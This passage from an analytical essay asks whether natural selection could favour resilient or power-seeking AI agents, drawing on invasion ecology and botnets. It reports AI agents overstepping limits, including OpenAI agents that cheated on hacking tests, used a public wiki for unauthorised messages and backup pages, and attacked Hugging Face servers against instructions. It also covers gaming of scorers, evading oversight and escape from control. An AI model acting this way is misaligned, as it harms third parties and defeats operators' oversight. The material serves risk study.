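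OpenLife contains a simple form of inheritance. The model retains nothing between sessions, so each session begins by reading files that earlier sessions wrote, including a description of the agent that the agent can edit. The agents' self-directed writing was hard to tell apart in early April but distinct by mid-May, so accumulated memories probably created some variation. But each session had only one successor, and selection requires some agents to leave more successors than others. The agents also designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new machine after the others had confirmed that its host was dead, but this would replace an agent without adding one.

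A developer in Poland reported a smaller test in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back projects. In August the developer gave one agent a server and 21.50 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) and told it to pay for itself. After a month the agent had earned 1.11 USDC. The developer estimated that the server cost about $10 a day, so the agent covered roughly 0.4 per cent of the month's server bill.

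The agent never sold anything to a customer of its own, but poor work was not the reason. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are payments offered for completing a set job. None were rejected, and two won first place, one in a field of 128 people. The developer then surveyed a registry of services that agents can sell to one another and found 15,155 listings with total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. A single gift-card service accounted for 68 per cent of those sales.

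Ecologists call the largest population that a place can support its *carrying capacity*. If every dollar spent through that registry were profit, the money would pay for about 107 servers at $300 a month each, or 34 without the gift cards. That limit would rise if the market grew, and it applies only to agents that pay for their servers with what they earn there, not to agents that steal computing power. The developer also warns that one agent run by one person cannot show whether agents in general can cover their own costs.

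*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) attributes the lack of self-supporting agents mainly to their unreliability over long periods and their difficulty modifying themselves without causing new faults. The Polish test suggests that a shortage of buyers can stop even a competent agent. More capable models would help with the technical problems but might do little about the shortage of buyers.

Some agents have emailed strangers in search of income. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on iLands, a network where agents offer services. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the network, that its listing had drawn no orders in 26 days, and that every action used up some of its budget. Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Other messages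 were closer to ordinary sales pitches. Two iLands agents offered competitor research and marketing help to the maker of DB Pro, a database program, and both said they were AI.

An appeal like Yun's is weak evidence of a drive to survive, because the company that runs the network decided that actions would use up a budget. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a sender that described itself as an agent with $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. That email is also weak evidence, because someone had set the target.

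PawLogic's *iLands launches*, a press release, claims that nobody scripted the agents' social behaviour, such as paying for virtual candles when another agent ran out of resources. Even if that is right, the shortage they were responding to was part of the design. iLands could still filter agents by how much they earn if higher earners run for longer. For selection over generations, successful agents would also have to start new agents that inherit their methods, and nobody has reported this happening.

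### Backup pages on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents faced active attempts to remove them. On 4 September, Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter described more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had turned the site into a message board, where they shared answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The number of agents is unknown because one agent can use several names.

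According to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*, an agent first managed to write to the site on 24 May, and mass coordination began on 16 June. The site's moderator had noticed spam on 2 June and spent part of each evening deleting pages by hand. On 19 June an agent wrote that the deletions seemed to be alphabetical, and agents made backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". Business Today (2026) reported that for several days agents added roughly 400 pages a day and the moderator removed roughly 100. The last edits came on 22 June, but cleanup took five more weeks.

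The activity more likely ended because the agents' runs finished or OpenAI stopped them than because of the moderator. One person deleting pages by hand each evening could not keep up, and the number of pages was still growing by about 300 a day.

The backup pages preserved messages rather than agents, although they look like an attempt to survive. A page could keep helping other agents after the run of the agent that wrote it had ended. The researchers who found the site think that OpenAI had given the agents questions to research on the web and allowed them to read but not to post. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes their conclusion that the agents communicated "primarily to help them succeed at their task". That goal is enough to make a page of answers worth backing up, even if no agent values its own continued operation.

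Training may also have played a part, but the researchers could not determine whether the agents were being trained or tested. During training, the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if sharing answers raised scores, later versions of the model would have inherited a stronger tendency to share them. Testing would not have had this effect, because it does not change the model's weights.

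Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports the view of Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, that the AI was merely doing what it was created to do and that the people and organisations behind it were responsible. He is probably right that the task explains most of the behaviour, but agents can pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody requested, and OpenAI does not seem to have asked for the messages. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced a statement in which the company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that its models had acted against its intentions.

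Investigators soon found similar messages elsewhere. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave one of the lower counts. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites, and Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the wiki, counted 23. The agents all appear to have been running on computers that OpenAI used, and no site supplied agents to another, so this was not spread in the ecological sense.

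### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began on 7 July, when OpenAI started a large test of its models' hacking ability. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each told to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

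OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data.

The agents' motive again came largely from their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had already worked out the secret string by cheating. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and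 it found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained the string, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period joined the attack. A few refused, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Following instructions therefore explains the agents' behaviour poorly, although some did follow instructions from other agents. OpenAI describes one that hesitated over running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

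The agents did not generally put their own survival first. Some coordinators recruited agents for experiments that would probably end those agents' runs or make them fail, because the results would help the rest. One agent agreed even though it had a very large budget left, reasoning that its chance of success was already close to zero. The shared project persisted partly because individual agents gave up their runs.

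The message board outlasted the agents that used it. Agents had used an earlier board during training since May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that carried it after an outage. The rebuild erased the messages, although the security staff in charge did not yet understand what the board was. Within about two days, newly launched agents were exchanging messages again. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Turing Post disagreed, pointing out that the agents still faced related tasks after OpenAI removed one channel.

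The details support Turing Post. The agent that founded the main board in July did not know that others had started a smaller one a few hours earlier. It thought of asking for help after trying for hours to solve its task. Agents with the same model, similar tasks and the same surroundings made the same discovery more than once. The new board was therefore closer to a second introduction from the same source than to the recovery of a damaged population.

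Training is the most likely reason so many agents were disposed to behave this way. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. It believes the communication grew out of exercises in which it had allowed agents to work together. Every copy of the model in the July test had the same weights. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

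Reinforcement during training is a kind of selection, but it belongs to the breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria. OpenAI's scoring rewarded something the company did not want, which supports the warning by Müller and colleagues that breeders of complex AI systems see only outward behaviour. This case is not evidence about selection in open environments, where no scorer decides what to strengthen.

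This tendency also depended on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Researchers who wanted to treat the tendency as a trait, as ecologists treat seed mass, would have to record the setting along with the model.

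Most of the agents in the attack, including its main coordinators, stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems until the company noticed on 19 July and began to stop the tests. Although the agents had gained access to a lot of other people's hardware, they stopped when OpenAI's runs did.

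### What the agents passed on

The agents left no known descendants, but their notes and habits spread. The founder of the main board gave a file of its findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of agents. Some conventions spread more widely. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its mailbox filled up. Some hours after that, an agent inspected a third mailbox and decided to adopt "this new convention", which is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By the end of 13 July, agents had used mailboxes in about 19,500 messages.

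The conventions varied, agents copied them, and some succeeded more than others, so selection could have acted on them. Some outlasted the agents that invented them. A later group rediscovered the board after 13 July and began signing messages to prove who had written them. But a convention can spread without helping the agents that use it to persist. Nobody has compared how long agents with and without mailboxes kept running, and OpenAI's budgets and shutdowns largely determined that anyway.

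None of the agents in these cases is known to have set up a working copy of its own model outside its operator's control. In laboratory tests, models have copied themselves to other machines, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in those machines. The tests show that models can copy themselves under conditions researchers arranged, but not whether the copies could pay for their own computing or avoid removal.

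### Who gets into the record

These cases are a poor sample of the agents people have released. A developer whose agent earns nothing in a week has little reason to write about it, so failures are probably missing here, as they are from many records of introduced species. Quiet successes may be missing too. The wiki came to light in late August, two months after the edits had stopped, because a few people went looking. Many investigators then found more sites by searching for the same usernames and strings of text, which misses agents that write little in public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more, so the number of known sites partly reflects how hard people have searched.

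Unusually, OpenAI knows how many agents it launched in the Hugging Face case, including those that never reached the board. But simply comparing the agents that reached the board with those that didn't would mislead, because their opportunities differed. Those that reached it had usually received an impossible task, and agents with more budget had longer to find the board. To learn whether some agents were more inclined than others to join, researchers would have to compare agents with the same task and budget. They would also need to check the results by hand, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

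No one has measured inherited differences in survival in any of these cases. Doing so would require at least two lineages that differed in some trait, a count of the successors each left without people's help, and evidence that the successors inherited the trait. In OpenAI's tests, an agent that joined the attack left no more copies than one that refused, because OpenAI decided how many to start. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and began training newer models to distrust unauthorised instructions, so the attack appears to have reduced that model's chances of leaving descendants.

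## When selection favours resilience

Resilience means continuing or recovering after a loss of resources or an attempt at removal. Several abilities can produce it, and a species or an agent may have one without the others.

| Part of resilience | A species that has it | Counterpart in an agent | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of varied conditions | Common carp live in warm or cool, clear or muddy water | Runs on many kinds of machine and model | Share of a fixed set of machines on which it works unchanged |
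| Flexible response (plasticity) | Oriental lady's thumb, an Asian herb, adjusts to dry sun and moist shade | Changes its methods when a website blocks it | How much more often it succeeds when free to change its methods |
| Dormancy | Fat hen seeds can survive in soil for decades | A stored copy that restarts later | Longest pause after which it resumes work |
| Regrowth from fragments | Johnsongrass regrows from pieces of underground stem | Rebuilds itself from a partial backup | Share of its files it can lose and still restart |
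| Spread over many sites | Black rats live on islands around the world | Copies with separate providers and accounts | Number of separate parties who must act to remove it |

Each part of resilience has a drawback. A stored agent earns nothing, just as a buried seed makes no seeds. Suppose one lineage of agents keeps every copy running and doubles each week, while another keeps a tenth of its copies in storage and so grows by a factor of 1.9 each week. After ten weeks without a purge, the first lineage is about 1.7 times as large as the second. If a purge instead removes every running copy in one of those weeks, the first lineage dies out, while the second still grows about 32-fold (1.9^9 × 0.1). Selection therefore favours dormancy only where purges happen often enough to outweigh the lost growth.

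### Resilient lineages of fragile individuals

A lineage can last for years even when its members are short-lived. The Mozi botnet is a network of hijacked devices, mostly home routers and video recorders. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found in *MoZombie* that half of its infections lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was about two days. Yet they counted about 12,500 infected hosts on a typical day. An infection that lasts two days shows up in about three daily counts, so Mozi must make roughly 4,000 new infections a day, including repeat infections of the same devices, to stay at that level.

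A few of its members are much more persistent. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 that stayed active throughout their survey of the network, and 71 per cent of the others had listed at least one of these 83 as a contact. Removing the 83 might break up the network's communications, but each infected device carries a copy of the malicious program and could keep infecting others.

A laboratory that measured only how long one agent resists shutdown would rate something like Mozi as weak. It would also need to measure how fast new agents replace those that are shut down.

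Spreading over many sites helps less when all the copies share a weakness. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lineages whose agents share weights and so can all fail at once, after which people choose which agents to restore. Each agent helps people with probability f, and helping costs it a share c of its copies. If a shared failure strikes with probability p in each generation, and people restore only the helpful agents, the lineage's long-run growth depends on f through

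(1 − p) log(1 − fc) + p log f

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the fraction of its agents that help is f = p/c, where p is the chance of a shared failure and c is the cost of helping. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost, that fraction is half. A lineage in which no agents help grows slightly faster until the first shared failure, and then dies out.

In this model, selection favours resilience that comes from being worth restoring, much as GPT-4o returned because its users wanted it back, but the effect is fragile. With the same numbers, selection favours giving no help at all if fewer than about 74 per cent of people's restorations go to the right agents, or if the lineage can restore itself at least 53 per cent as well as people can. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for real agents.

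### Whether flexibility helps

*How ecological and evolutionary theory expanded the 'ideal weed' concept* explains two ways plasticity could help an invader. A "jack-of-all-trades" copes in many different places, and an agent like this would keep running when money was short. A "master-of-some" makes unusually good use of favourable conditions, so it would expand quickly when it found an unguarded account.

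In 2011 Davidson, Jennions and Nicotra pooled data on 75 pairs of invasive and native species. *A Test for Pre-Adapted Phenotypic Plasticity in the Invasive Tree Acer negundo* reports their conclusion that the invaders were more plastic whichever traits researchers had measured. But greater plasticity was only sometimes associated with greater fitness, and the non-invasive species coped at least as well when resources were scarce. This pattern fits the master-of-some better than the jack-of-all-trades, and most people would not call it resilience.

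Other reviews found no difference in plasticity between invasive and non-invasive species. In Matzek's pines, the invaders tended to be more plastic in 15 of the 17 traits, but none of the differences was significant. Many of those traits vary together, so the 15 weak differences are not independent evidence. *Traits correlate with invasive success more than plasticity* draws the conclusion in its title from three related species of *Centaurea*, a group that includes knapweeds.

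A rigid agent can outcompete a flexible one if it earns more on every website. Suppose one agent keeps the same methods and earns $12 a day on any site, while another adjusts its methods and earns $10 a day on some sites and $4 on others.

Flexibility can still replace local adaptation when a species enters new habitats. For *Phenotypic Plasticity and Population Differentiation in an Ongoing Species Invasion*, Matesanz, Horgan-Kobelski and Sultan (2012) grew 165 genetic lines of Oriental lady's thumb from nine American populations in dry sun and moist shade. Lines from all nine populations responded in broadly similar ways, which suggests the species did not need a separate local form for each habitat.

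Plasticity can evolve to be higher or lower after a population arrives in a new environment. *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments* lists an invasive plant population that had become more plastic than its revived ancestors, and invasive fish that were less plastic than fish from their native range. A general-purpose AI model is already very flexible when its developer releases it, so any benefit from flexibility could come from sorting alone.

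### How resistance evolves

Glyphosate, the most widely used herbicide, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need for growth. A mutation can change the enzyme's shape so that glyphosate binds to it poorly. Other mutations make a plant produce more of the enzyme, break the herbicide down or store it where it does little harm. According to Vila-Aiub's *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* (2019), these mutations are very rare in unsprayed fields. But some exist before anyone sprays. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* cites resistance in plant populations never exposed to a herbicide.

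Spraying weeds with a herbicide kills most of those that aren't resistant, so the next generation comes largely from the resistant few. *No evidence for early fitness penalty in glyphosate‐resistant biotypes of Conyza canadensis* reports that at least 40 weed species had evolved resistance to the herbicide glyphosate by 2019. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way, and they can also pick up resistance genes from one another.

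Antibiotic-resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than susceptible ones where nobody uses the drug, because the resistance mutation alters something the cell needs. Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, pooled measurements of 179 mutations in eight species of bacteria. On average, the resistant bacteria went through 88 per cent as many doublings as otherwise identical susceptible ones, although some mutations reduced growth little or not at all.

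Whether resistance spreads depends on this cost and on how often people use the drug. If s is the share of doublings that resistant bacteria lose, k the share of susceptible bacteria that each treatment kills, and n the number of times susceptible bacteria double, then T treatments multiply the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by

2^(−sn) / (1 − k)^T

If resistance slows growth by the average 12 per cent (s = 0.12), the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria falls to 0.08 of its starting value over 30 doublings without treatment. A drug that kills 90 per cent of susceptible bacteria and no resistant ones multiplies the ratio by ten. One treatment in that time therefore leaves the ratio at 0.82 of its starting value, so resistance still declines, while two treatments raise it about eightfold. Resistance holds steady with about one treatment every 28 doublings. If the mutation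 doesn't slow growth, any treatment favours resistance.

An agent that disguises its activity might likewise copy itself more slowly than one that does not. Selection would favour disguise only if providers searched for agents often enough and caught a large enough share of the undisguised ones.

When people stop using a drug, resistance sometimes declines. After China banned the antibiotic colistin from animal feed in 2017, resistance to it in *E. coli* sampled from humans fell from 19 to 5 per cent, according to *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*. Reduced fitness caused by resistance may also explain why resistant weeds spread more slowly than expected on the Canadian Prairies, as *Rate of herbicide resistant weed development* suggests.

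In other cases, resistance persists. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes a classic experiment in which *E. coli* kept its resistance to streptomycin without the drug, because further mutations made up for the loss of fitness. Similarly, an agent could keep disguising itself when it no longer needs to, if it found a faster way to do so.

Vila-Aiub's simulation of goosegrass shows both outcomes. One mutation gives this weed moderate resistance to glyphosate with no measurable loss of fitness. A double mutation gives strong resistance but badly weakens plants that inherit it from both parents. Under repeated spraying, the double mutation rose from one gene copy in ten billion to 90 per cent within 50 generations. Vila-Aiub then simulated 50 generations without spraying, starting from roughly equal shares of the two. The double mutation fell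 from 53 to 3 per cent, but the single mutation took its place, and the original susceptible form still made up only 0.2 per cent. Ending a control measure can therefore remove resistance that weakens its carriers but leave resistance that does not.

### Whether imperfect control breeds escape

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues apply this reasoning to any imperfect control of reproduction. They expect such control to select most strongly for traits that enable escape.

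Removing agents selects for resilience only if the survivors escaped because of a trait they pass on. Suppose a cloud provider removes 95 per cent of the rogue agents on its machines and misses the rest because its scan happened to skip one data centre. The survivors are no better at hiding than the agents it removed, and neither are their copies. If the scan instead missed them because they imitate ordinary customers, their copies will do the same.

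Controls on AI also differ from antibiotics because developers and providers spare agents that comply, whereas a bacterium cannot escape a drug by being harmless. Lo and Zhao model this difference with four types of agent. Self-directed agents put all their resources into copying themselves. Compliant agents give up 10 per cent of their copies to help people. A third type gives up 15 per cent to appear compliant, and a fourth gives up 20 per cent to copy itself where nobody can penalise it. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant agents, and any agent they judge self-directed loses a share of its copies as a penalty. The table shows each type's growth relative to an agent that gives up no copies and is never penalised.

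| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant agents grow fastest when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, agents that only appear compliant do better, because compliant ones keep losing copies to mistaken penalties. If evaluation were more accurate, with an error rate of 5 per cent, compliant agents would grow fastest at every penalty above about 11 per cent.

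In this model imperfect control can favour compliance, so the claim does not hold for every kind of control. But the example uses invented values for the burdens of escaping and complying. If escaping were less of a burden than complying, escaped agents would outgrow compliant ones whatever the penalty. The claim is most likely to hold for agents that have already escaped, since anyone who finds them will probably try to remove them all and compliance will no longer protect them.

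### Eradications on islands

Conservation teams that remove invasive animals from islands also try to leave none behind, and they usually succeed. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872. Excluding islands that the animals later reinvaded, 88 per cent of completed attempts succeeded. The success rate was also 88 per cent for rats, which teams mostly poisoned, and 73 per cent for mice.

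These figures somewhat overstate the method's success. Invaders returned after 167 eradications, and counting those as failures would lower the overall success rate to 78 per cent. Spatz and colleagues also note that teams underreport failures. Still, the animals that reinvaded were new arrivals rather than survivors that had resisted eradication.

Rats can evolve resistance to poison. British farmers used warfarin for years, and resistant rats became common in several areas. Resistance is less of a problem when teams eradicate rats from islands, partly because they mostly use stronger poisons and partly because island populations have less chance to adapt.

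One reason is that the islands are usually small. About 78 per cent of successful rodent eradications took place on islands smaller than 100 hectares, according to *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*. Suppose one rat in 100,000 carries a gene for resistance. An island with 2,000 rats has only a 2 per cent chance of having at least one resistant rat, while a region with ten million rats would have about 100. Island populations also often descend from a few founders, so they tend to have less heritable variation than their size suggests.

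Eradication is also fast. A team that baits a whole island within weeks leaves the survivors little time to breed. It may not need to kill every animal if the population falls below the Allee threshold, the size below which it tends to die out. When farmers kill most of their rats each winter and let the rest breed, they repeat the selection every year.

The same race would determine whether people could remove a population of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of finding a change that defeats the removal method and passing it on. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 21 per cent if removal takes a day, and it is almost certain if removal takes a month.

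Agents on the internet would have advantages that island rats lack. They could be far more numerous, they could design changes instead of waiting for mutations, and their stored copies could survive a search. But if they all depend on one company's model or servers, that company can stop them faster than poison kills rats. Agents could also be cleared from a closed corporate network, much as rats can be cleared from a small island, provided that nobody lets the agents back in.

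### Worms that outlived their makers

Mozi has already survived an attempt to eradicate it, which many people thought had succeeded. In late 2023, somebody sent its devices an update that shut the malicious program down. Nobody knows who sent it, though the candidates include Mozi's own makers and the Chinese authorities. About two years later, Mozi's daily numbers were still in line with the 10,000 to 20,000 that earlier studies had found.

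Mozi lasted without evolving. Mohammed and colleagues collected copies of it for months and found five variants, none of them new. The newest software flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Mozi copies itself without changing, so the devices that escaped the shutdown had nothing new to pass on, and after two years of imperfect control it was no better at escaping that control.

Its design did help, because each infected device supplies the program to others, so there is no central server for the police to seize. By comparison, a botnet that still had active operators relied on only seven download servers.

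The supply of vulnerable devices seems to explain changes in how many the program infects. In September 2025, infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, although the program had not changed. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, insecure devices had come online. One of the five variants spread sharply in the affected networks, but perhaps only because it reached them first.

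Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from November 2008, allows a better test because researchers can compare the same worm across countries. It defended itself by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, long after the worm's makers had abandoned it. In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year, or halved about every 18 months.

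At its peak, Conficker had infected as few as 0.01 per cent of broadband subscribers in some countries and more than 1 per cent in others. National differences in IT development and software piracy explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy. Before Conficker appeared, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that the worm first used, but people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates.

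Countries with national programmes to help owners clean up infected machines did not get rid of the worm noticeably faster than others. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of the vulnerable versions of Windows, so the remaining victims were people who replaced their computers less often than average.

Unpatched machines largely determined how common the Conficker worm became in each country. The worm's defences may still have mattered, but they were much the same everywhere, so comparing countries cannot show their effect. To measure it, researchers would have to release worms with and without those defences on the same closed network.

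For an AI agent, the equivalent supply is the neglected machines that could run it. That supply is small while capable models need specialised chips, but it would grow quickly if such models could run on the ordinary computers that nobody updates.

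## When selection favours power-seeking

A worm such as Mozi can last for years just by copying itself. That is evidence about resilience, but weak evidence about whether selection also favours agents that gather more resources or influence than they need.

### Competition, reproduction and parasitism

Competition is the closest thing in ecology to power-seeking, and it takes two forms. An organism can use up a resource its neighbours need, or it can directly keep them away from that resource. Fast reproduction and parasitism can also take resources from others, but they work differently. The table shows how each strategy would use a small surplus.

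| Strategy | A species that follows it | A program or agent that follows it | Use for a spare $100 of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using up a shared resource | Zebra mussels filter plankton from the water | An agent takes every cheap server on offer | Rent more servers |
| Excluding rivals | Argentine ants drive native ants away from food | Mirai, a botnet from 2016, shut down rival malicious programs on the devices it infected | Lock other agents out |
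| Fast reproduction | Groundsel, a garden weed, goes from seed to seed within weeks | A worm copies itself to every machine it can reach | Start more copies at once |
| Parasitism | Dodder draws sugar from other plants | A parasite in Tierra runs its neighbour's copying code | Look for more agents to exploit |

Only the first two resemble power-seeking, and only when the agent takes more than it needs. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, classes an attack on another agent as self-preservation if the attacker needs it for short-term survival, such as to avoid starving, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has plenty. The attacks may look identical, so an observer has to know what the attacker already had.

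Crowding favours agents that can live on little over agents that take a lot, unless excluding rivals is possible and cheap. The ecologist David Tilman showed that when several species depend on one scarce resource, the species that can live on the least of it tends to exclude the others. Similarly, two kinds of agent might sell the same service, one with running costs of $10 a day and the other with costs of $2. As the cheaper kind multiplies, earnings per agent fall towards $2 a day, and the expensive kind dies out unless it can shut its rivals out of the market.

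### Whether invaders evolve into stronger competitors

In 1995 the ecologists Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed that plants introduced to a new region evolve to compete better. The insects that eat a plant at home are often missing there, so its defences against them bring no benefit. Selection should then favour plants that put those resources into growth instead. They tested this with purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant that has spread through North American marshes. Under the same conditions, plants from American stock grew larger than plants from European stock, as predicted.

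Later tests gave mixed results. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey found that many introduced plants had evolved since their arrival, but not in the way the hypothesis predicts. Plants from introduced populations grew larger than those from native populations when they had no competitors. Across species, however, they were no better at competing and had not lost their defences.

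This is evidence that selection after arrival often favours growth, but only weak evidence that it favours the ability to beat rivals. One possible reason is that many invasive plants spread across disturbed ground, where fast growers meet few strong competitors.

An escaped AI agent would also be free of some constraints, such as having to wait for a person's approval before it spends money. Descendants that stopped waiting could copy themselves faster. Selection would then remove a restraint without favouring power-seeking, although an unrestrained agent may do as much damage as a power-seeking one. The comparison with introduced plants is loose, because many of them have left their main enemies behind, whereas an escaped agent would still face security staff.

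### Fast copiers and parasites in digital evolution

Experiments with self-copying programs show which strategies appear first when nobody chooses the winners. In Tierra, Tom Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, and the parasites that soon appeared had only 45. Later, other programs evolved that captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Capturing processor time is closer to power-seeking, but it arose only once there were parasites to exploit. Self-sufficient programs also became shorter, and one copied itself with only 22 instructions.

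Selection in Tierra favoured short programs when every program received the same number of processor steps per turn, because short programs finished copying themselves sooner. Ray could remove this advantage by allotting steps in proportion to program length, or favour long programs by giving them an even larger share. The pricing of computing power could have similar effects on AI agents. A free allowance for each account favours many small agents, while a bulk discount favours agents that build up large holdings.

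*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes a different system, in which programs copy their neighbours instead of themselves. Short parasites arose almost immediately, and the programs that did the copying became shorter too. The population died out in 12 of 20 runs. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps, because programs could interact only with their neighbours on a grid and some groups stayed out of the parasites' reach.

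In the run the three researchers examined most closely, the copiers then evolved to be slower. Before copying a neighbour, a program overwrote itself with its own code, which slowed the parasites as well as the copiers. If copying takes one step per instruction, a parasite of 20 instructions can be copied 3.25 times as fast as a copier of 65. Adding 65 wasted steps to both reduces that advantage to about 1.5 times (130/85).

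Later copiers evolved checks that shut out programs lacking certain code. At one point the checks worked so well that only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasites. The checks then lost their value, simpler and faster copiers spread again, and parasites returned.

In both systems, short and parasitic programs came first, and programs that controlled access to resources came later, in response to parasites. Neither system can show whether gathering a surplus helps, because their programs could not save processor time or exchange it for protection. AI agents can save money and buy computing power with it, so reserves may be more useful to them.

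### Cheap copies and large reserves

Duplicating an AI agent can require copying very little data. OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into an agent, and a set of text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much. An agent that pays to use a company's model doesn't need to copy the weights. It needs only to copy the text files and start OpenClaw on another server.

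Some people who study this risk therefore forecast that the first agents to spread by themselves will be cheap and numerous, and that agents which invest more in each copy may come later. Ecologists have a standard equation for the underlying idea:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the type with the highest r becomes more common. As N approaches K, growth slows and the ability to cope with crowding matters more. Ecologists now consider it too crude to divide species into these two types, but fast growth is still an advantage in empty environments. Cheap agents of this kind would still depend on the few companies that sell access to capable models.

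Language-model agents already differ in how much energy they save before reproducing. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed them in a simulated landscape where they gathered energy and could reproduce once they had 150 units. Most reproduced near that minimum, while others built up larger reserves first. Food was plentiful and few agents died, so the simulation could not show whether reserves help when food is scarce.

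Hard times can reverse the outcome. In a hypothetical example, a fast copier makes three copies of itself each generation, while a resource-gatherer puts more into reserves and makes only 1.4 on average. Only the copies that survive continue to the next generation.

| Conditions | Fast copier | Resource-gatherer | Ahead after ten generations from equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 × 50% = 1.5 | 1.4 × 95% = 1.33 | Fast copier, by 3.3 to 1 |
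| Harsh | 3 × 30% = 0.9 | 1.4 × 85% = 1.19 | Resource-gatherer, by 16 to 1 |

In harsh conditions the fast copier's population shrinks while the gatherer's grows. The fast copier does better whenever its copies are at least 47 per cent as likely to survive as the gatherer's (1.4/3). If mild and harsh generations come in irregular order, the gatherer does better in the long run once about 30 per cent of generations are harsh. Whether selection favours resource-gathering "in most environments" therefore depends on how much reserves protect an agent and how often it needs protection.

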